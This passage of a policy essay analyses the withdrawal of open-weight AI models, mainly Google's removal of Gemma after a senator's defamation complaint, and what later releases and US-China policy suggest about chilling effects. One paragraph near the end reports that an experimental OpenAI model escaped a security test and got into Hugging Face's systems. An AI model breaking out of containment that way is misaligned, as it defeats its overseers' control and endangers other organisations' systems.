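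In the senator's case, the developer should close the hosted page or filter it within a day or so, then test the model on her name and many others. The weights should stay available with a prominent warning until the developer can publish a better version. Deleting them would take the model away from people who use it to sort emails or translate, and would do little for her. By this standard, Google chose roughly the right form of withdrawal in October 2025. But it was wrong to remove larger models that hadn't shown the fault, at least in Castro's brief test, and it should have published its results, a proper explanation and conditions for return.

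The private citizen should get the same response, and the criteria would make more difference in her case. Without them, her email would probably wait in a queue, because no journalist is going to call about it. Her case may also be worse. A model's training data contains less about her than about a senator, so its answer may contain more fabrications, and a prospective employer who reads it has fewer ways to check it.

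The abuse-image model is a very different case. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse material. Radel-Cormann (2026) explains in *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* that since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned placing a system on the market if its purpose is to generate such material. The ban doesn't require anyone to measure how often the model succeeds, and measuring this would mean producing the images, which is itself a crime in many countries unless the law makes an exception for safety testing. A hub should instead judge such a model from its description, its training material and what the uploader has written about it, then remove it at once and report the uploader to the police.

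The general-purpose image model it was derived from is a harder case. Its developer didn't intend this use, and the EU ban covers unintended output only if people can get it "without requiring significant technical modification". Retraining a model on abusive material would probably count as significant modification, which would leave the original developer outside the ban. If users could get the same images from the original by rewording a prompt, the developer would have to add safeguards or stop offering it. Because some remedies aren't available to every provider, the legislators write in the regulation's recitals that corrective measures should be reasonable given how the provider released the system, and they mention open-source releases as an example.

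### Where the criteria conflict

The sharpest conflict is between giving users notice and making the withdrawal effective. A few weeks' warning helps a company replace a faulty language model, but it also gives people time to save a model they fear losing, as users did when Civitai tightened its rules. A developer should give notice when the users are mostly people it wants to help, and none when copying would be the main harm. Many models have both kinds of user, and the developer then has to decide based on how severe the harm is.

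Publishing the reasons for a withdrawal raises a similar problem. A detailed account of a fault lets outsiders check the decision, but it can also show people how to exploit the fault or which file to look for. That risk justifies leaving out file names and working prompts, but not the number of false answers, which would not help anyone exploit the fault.

A fault can also be severe but rare, as when a model falsely accuses real people of murder once in ten thousand answers. The decision about a hosted page should depend on the expected number of false accusations, which is the rate multiplied by the number of relevant questions. At that rate, a page that gets a hundred such questions a year will produce about one false accusation a century, while a page that gets a million a year will produce about two a week. The same weights could therefore be acceptable on a little-used developer site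 but unacceptable in a search engine.

### Acting before the tests are finished

The most serious objection to all this testing is that people go on getting hurt while it takes place. Some simple arithmetic shows when a developer should close a page first and test afterwards. Let p be the probability that the fault is real and serious, h the daily harm through that page if it is, and r the share of that harm that closing the page would prevent rather than move elsewhere. Let c be the daily cost to legitimate users. Closing the page during testing is worthwhile if

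p × r × h > c

Suppose h is 10 units of harm a day. Closing a chat page might prevent 90% of that harm, while its users lose only 1 unit of benefit because they can reach the model in other ways. Closing the page is then worthwhile if p is above 1/9, or about 11%. Closing the official download page might prevent only 20% of the harm, because many users would find a copy, and the loss to users might be 1.5 units, so p would have to be above 75%. These numbers are invented, and a developer will have to guess at its own, but they show why a screenshot that justifies closing a web page can fall far short of justifying deletion of the weights.

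This supports people who argue that removing a hosted page needs less proof than deleting a model's weights, because removing a page causes little disruption and can be reversed. They are right about the disruption, but the two actions differ less in reversibility than they seem to, since a developer can also upload deleted weights again. By then, though, installations will have failed and some users will have switched to strangers' copies.

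A developer should treat a public figure's complaint like any other, even though it may be the first sign of a much wider fault. Blackburn's complaint was such a sign, given how often Gemma 3 makes things up about names that don't exist. The right response is to test other names, and a dentist's complaint is just as good a reason to do that. If the tests show that the model accuses many people of crimes, the developer has grounds for a broader withdrawal, regardless of who complained first.

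The drawback of a low standard of proof for closing hosted pages is that if a company will close one on an 11% suspicion, politicians will learn that they can get pages closed by asking, and most of the models they complain about will turn out to be no worse than others. The best protection is a time limit on closures based on thin evidence. After, say, 14 days, the developer would have to reopen the page or publish test results that justify keeping it shut. Under that rule, Google would have had until 14 November 2025 to do one or the other with Gemma.

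## Whether withdrawals change what developers release next

A complaint about one model could also affect the release of other models. Developers who saw Google remove Gemma from AI Studio may have decided to publish less, or more cautiously. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when fear of the consequences keeps people from doing something lawful. Google is the best developer to check for this effect because it released a new generation of Gemma five months after the removal, with much the same documentation as the old one.

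A worried developer could change its releases in at least six ways, and most of them would leave a trace:

1. Fewer open releases: it would skip a generation or keep the weights private.
2. More testing: its documents would describe new tests for false claims about real people.
3. No public chat page: it would publish the weights but give visitors nowhere to try the model.
4. Narrower stated uses: it would stop recommending the model for chatbots or for answering questions.
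5. A different licence: tighter, to forbid whatever caused the trouble, or looser, to leave responsibility with whoever runs the model.
6. More refusals: the new model would decline questions about named people more often than the old one.

### What Google changed between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4

Google doesn't seem to have released less since the removal. It published a new Gemma model in December 2025, less than two months later, and Gemma 4 the following April. It still offers the earlier versions for download.

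Google did drop one size, the one-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 that Castro blamed for the accusation. The smallest Gemma 4 has 2.3 billion weights, or 5.1 billion counting its large lookup tables. Google does not seem to have lost faith in very small models, since in December it released FunctionGemma, which has only 270 million weights. Better phones are therefore a more likely explanation for the change than Blackburn's complaint.

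The documents that come with the two generations differ less than one might expect.

| | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about facts | The models "are not knowledge bases" and may get facts wrong | Identical |
| Recommended uses | Include chatbots and answering questions on specific topics | Still include both |
| Safety tests closest to false accusations | "Harmful associations or inaccuracies" | None listed |
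| SimpleQA scores | Published | Not published |
| Ban on generating defamation | Yes | No |
| AI Studio at launch | Yes | Yes, for the two larger models |

The warning about factual errors in Google's model cards is the obvious place to look for any effect of Blackburn's complaint. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 model card* (2025) warns that the models may produce "incorrect or outdated factual statements". Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, the card for the largest new model, uses the same words a year later. Neither card warns that a model may invent a crime and attribute it to a real person.

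The recommended uses are also hard to reconcile with Google's explanation for the removal. According to TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model*, Google said it had never intended Gemma to answer general questions from the public. Yet both cards recommend it for chatbots and virtual assistants, which the public often uses. Google could reply that developers are supposed to add safeguards before giving the public access, and both cards encourage that. Google did drop "question answering" from the opening description, which now mentions coding. This is a slight narrowing, but it probably has more to do with what customers want in 2026 than with the removal.

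Google published less about tests relevant to Blackburn's complaint for Gemma 4 than for Gemma 3. For Gemma 3, it listed tests for bias, stereotyping and "harmful associations or inaccuracies", and reported progress on ungrounded inferences, which are roughly conclusions that nothing in the input supports. The five categories it lists for Gemma 4 are child sexual abuse material, dangerous content, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. A false account of a senator's past, written in neutral language, need not fall under any of them. Google reports that Gemma 4 goes through the same safety evaluations as Gemini. Those evaluations may be stricter, and Google may still run the old tests without listing them.

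When Google launched Gemma 3, Farabet and Warkentin wrote that the company adjusts the intensity of its testing to a model's capabilities. This is sensible for weapons, since a weak model can't help much with them, but it is a poor rule for false accusations because the smallest Gemma 3 models contain the least factual knowledge. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) doesn't describe any extra factual testing for small models.

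The Gemma Team also left out the scores that would help an outsider judge Gemma 4's factual accuracy. Google DeepMind had published Gemma 3's SimpleQA results, and Google still charts them on its Gemma 3 page, along with a test of whether answers stick to documents the user supplies. The Gemma 4 scores cover mathematics, coding, images and tool use, but neither of these tests. Google may have omitted them because it thought buyers no longer cared about them, or because a small model's SimpleQA score would be embarrassing.

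In the new report, the Gemma Team writes that to reduce hallucinations, it included training examples of hedging and refusal. Although this looks like an answer to Blackburn, nearly the same sentence appears in *Gemma* (2024), the paper on the first generation, published about a year and a half before her letter.

Gemma 4's main training data also stops in January 2025, nine months before the complaint, so it can't include the press coverage reporting that the story about Blackburn was false. If the model answers her question correctly, the reason must be better general behaviour, later training or luck.

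It is unknown whether Gemma 4 refuses more questions about named people than the earlier generation. The Gemma Team says it kept "unjustified refusals low" but gives no figure for questions about named people. Anyone with a decent computer could find out by downloading both generations and asking each the same few hundred questions about real people.

The licence changed the most, and it became looser. The terms for earlier Gemma models included Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which forbade users to generate defamatory content. Gemma 4, released after Blackburn's defamation complaint, uses the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such ban. The change probably mattered little to anyone in Blackburn's position, because the ban was aimed at users who set out to mislead people, and she complained that the model made something up when asked.

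Google has only partly stopped hosting Gemma. It put the two larger Gemma 4 models in AI Studio at release, but not the smaller ones. If the withdrawal affected the release at all, it was probably by keeping the smaller models out of AI Studio, though convenience explains their absence about as well.

### OpenAI and Meta became cautious earlier

OpenAI tested gpt-oss heavily before publishing the weights in August 2025, nearly three months before the Gemma removal. According to Zhang, the company examined how well the model resisted tampering and how much it could help someone develop biological weapons. On a test of troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually pick up in a laboratory, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

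OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that doing so could add new biological capabilities. Other open-weight models, including DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, had performed about as well, so the added risk may have looked small. These biological tests didn't measure false statements, so similar tests after a senator's letter wouldn't show that the letter had made developers more cautious.

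Meta also became more cautious about open release before Blackburn complained, so her complaint can't have caused the change. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that open release was good for Meta and for the world. A year later he wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released openly, because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. He may also have had commercial reasons.

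A developer could still cite Gemma's removal as a reason for its later decisions. Google doesn't mention the removal in the Gemma 4 report or on the model card. While Starbuck's suit is pending, that omission is weak evidence that the removal had no effect. A small company that dropped its plans for an open model would probably not publish its reasons.

### Competition from China

Google has a strong commercial reason to keep publishing Gemma, even if a senator objects to it. The Gemma Team's report includes a 19 June 2026 ranking of leading open-weight models from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Every open model in the ranking except Gemma is Chinese.

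The top one, GLM 5.1, had a rating of 1475, and Gemma 4's largest model had 1451. On this scale, a model that leads another by d points should win about this share of votes between them, leaving ties aside:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

GLM 5.1's 24-point lead over Gemma 4 gives it about 53% of the votes between them, although it has 24 times as many weights. The same formula gives Gemma 4 about 62% against the largest Gemma 3. Google chose which models to show, but these results suggest why it would want to stay in this market. A complaint would have to put much more at risk than a free web page to make Google leave.

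By summer 2026 the argument in Washington over open models was about China. In *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, Chow (2026) described growing speculation that the Trump administration would restrict open models, both for national security and to slow the spread of Chinese ones. On 27 July Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. In *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, Feng (2026) called it the largest open-weight model so far.

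Three days before that, a group of companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft had asked policymakers to promote open weights, according to Fortune (2026). *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), which the companies signed, argues that downloadable models increase competition and keep customers from being locked into one provider, and that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. It admits that developers lose control of published weights, but calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and warns against premature restrictions that would drive innovation overseas.

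Twenty-five companies signed the letter at first, and OpenAI, Google and SpaceX joined over the weekend, according to *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026). Microsoft eventually counted more than 270 signatories. Anthropic did not sign, though Constantin points out that it had made the letter's argument on its own behalf in June, when the government's order shut off Fable 5.

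That comparison is only partly fair. Even in June, Anthropic accepted that the government should have the power to block unsafe models. A company can object to one order and still think publishing powerful weights is a bad idea.

The open letter's signatories don't mention Gemma. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, read the letter as an attempt to prevent limits on open models, and thought the worry reasonable "given what happened to Claude Fable 5". If any withdrawal influenced this debate, it was probably that one, because losing a leading commercial model threatened these companies much more than losing Gemma's page in AI Studio.

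Google's signature is weak evidence against a chilling effect. A company afraid of open release would be unlikely to campaign for it, but signing required almost nothing of Google, and by the Monday people would have noticed if it hadn't signed.

### What Congress wants now

In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a joint investigation into American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. Their chairmen compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress had to spend $5 billion to replace. They consider models harder to remove than the equipment, because someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

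Blackburn makes that point about Gemma's "downstream applications", but the chairmen conclude that America should build open-weight models that can compete with the Chinese ones on price and performance. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists this among the report's 12 recommendations, along with barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Gemma is close to what the chairmen are asking for, so a developer deciding whether to publish weights now faces conflicting demands from members of Congress to shut its model down and to release more models like it.

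The chairmen also worry about misuse, which could limit open releases far more than defamation does. They cite an American developer's report that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu can build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. They add that anyone can strip the safeguards from such a model with a few thousand dollars of computing. A developer that withheld its weights for this reason would be responding to a much larger danger than one false answer about a senator.

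None of this had become a ban by the time the chairmen reported. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described a September bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The main federal measure was an executive order of 2 June. According to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026), it directs agencies to develop a voluntary process for evaluating the most advanced models, possibly with government access up to 30 days before they are released to other trusted partners. The order doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. The House recommendations aren't binding, and no federal rule against publishing or using open weights appears to have followed in the two weeks since.

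### Do users want models that nobody can switch off?

A withdrawal could also push developers towards more open release. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* claims that this is already happening. It says the government has used the June framework to delay releases from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that, according to unnamed reports, this leverage is pushing some developers towards open weights because no provider can then be pressured into switching them off. OpenMined, a non-profit, doesn't name the developers, and it promotes its own alternative to both open and closed models. Its reasoning is still plausible, because a developer who fears a politician's complaint might well conclude that the risk comes from the hosted page rather than the downloadable weights.

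OpenMined's main example is about users. In summer 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a security test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's security team tried to analyze the attack logs with hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the request because the logs were full of malicious code. The team used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. Nobody had withdrawn a model, but the team found that a hosted model can become unavailable just when it's needed, which is a good reason to keep a downloaded one in reserve.

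One incident at a company whose business is hosting open models is weak evidence about other firms. OpenMined also cites a 2025 survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs, in which 37% used five or more models. A firm with five models is better protected if one becomes unavailable, but it may have chosen them because each is cheap or good at a different job.

The House investigation is more informative about motives, because the committees obtained documents and briefings from companies that had adopted open weights. They found that cost, customisation and performance were driving adoption. They don't emphasise fear that a hosted model might disappear, but they were investigating dependence on China and may not have asked about that fear. DoorDash, one of the three companies they examined, had also signed the July letter, which included the argument about lock-in.

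Companies that run their own copies of a model are protected from losing it, whatever their motives. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), and one assistant handles roughly 80,000 customer interactions a day. The House chairmen mention reports that Beijing may restrict foreign access to its most advanced models. That could deprive Airbnb of the next version, but it wouldn't stop the one it already runs. The Fable 5 shutdown gave firms that depend on a hosted model a good reason to want the same protection. A survey of whether those firms have since started keeping a downloaded substitute would be more useful than another count of how many models they use.

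### How much of a chilling effect is there?

There is little sign that the removal discouraged Google from publishing weights. It went on releasing models, loosened the licence and kept recommending Gemma for chatbots. The evidence is somewhat more consistent with Google becoming more careful about which Gemma models it put on a public page. But that interpretation rests only on a five-month gap and the absence of the smallest models, which Google has not explained.

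The idea that withdrawals have a chilling effect on other developers is mostly conjecture. The effect may still exist, particularly among small companies, which can't absorb a lawsuit or a week of bad headlines the way Google can. It would be hard to detect, because outsiders couldn't distinguish a start-up that decided not to open a chat page after reading about Gemma from one that couldn't afford the servers.

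Better evidence wouldn't be very hard to collect. A researcher could take the open-weight models released in the year before and the year after October 2025, and record how many came with a public chat page from the developer. American developers have more to fear from a US senator than European or Chinese ones do, so the others can serve as a rough comparison:

effect = (change among American developers) − (change among the others)

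Suppose the share with a chat page fell from 60% to 50% in America and from 60% to 55% elsewhere. The estimated effect would be a five-point fall, since the other five points would probably have been lost anyway. The method assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful in a year when Chinese companies were competing hard for users. The Fable 5 order would also make the result harder to interpret, so the researcher should look separately at the months before June 2026.
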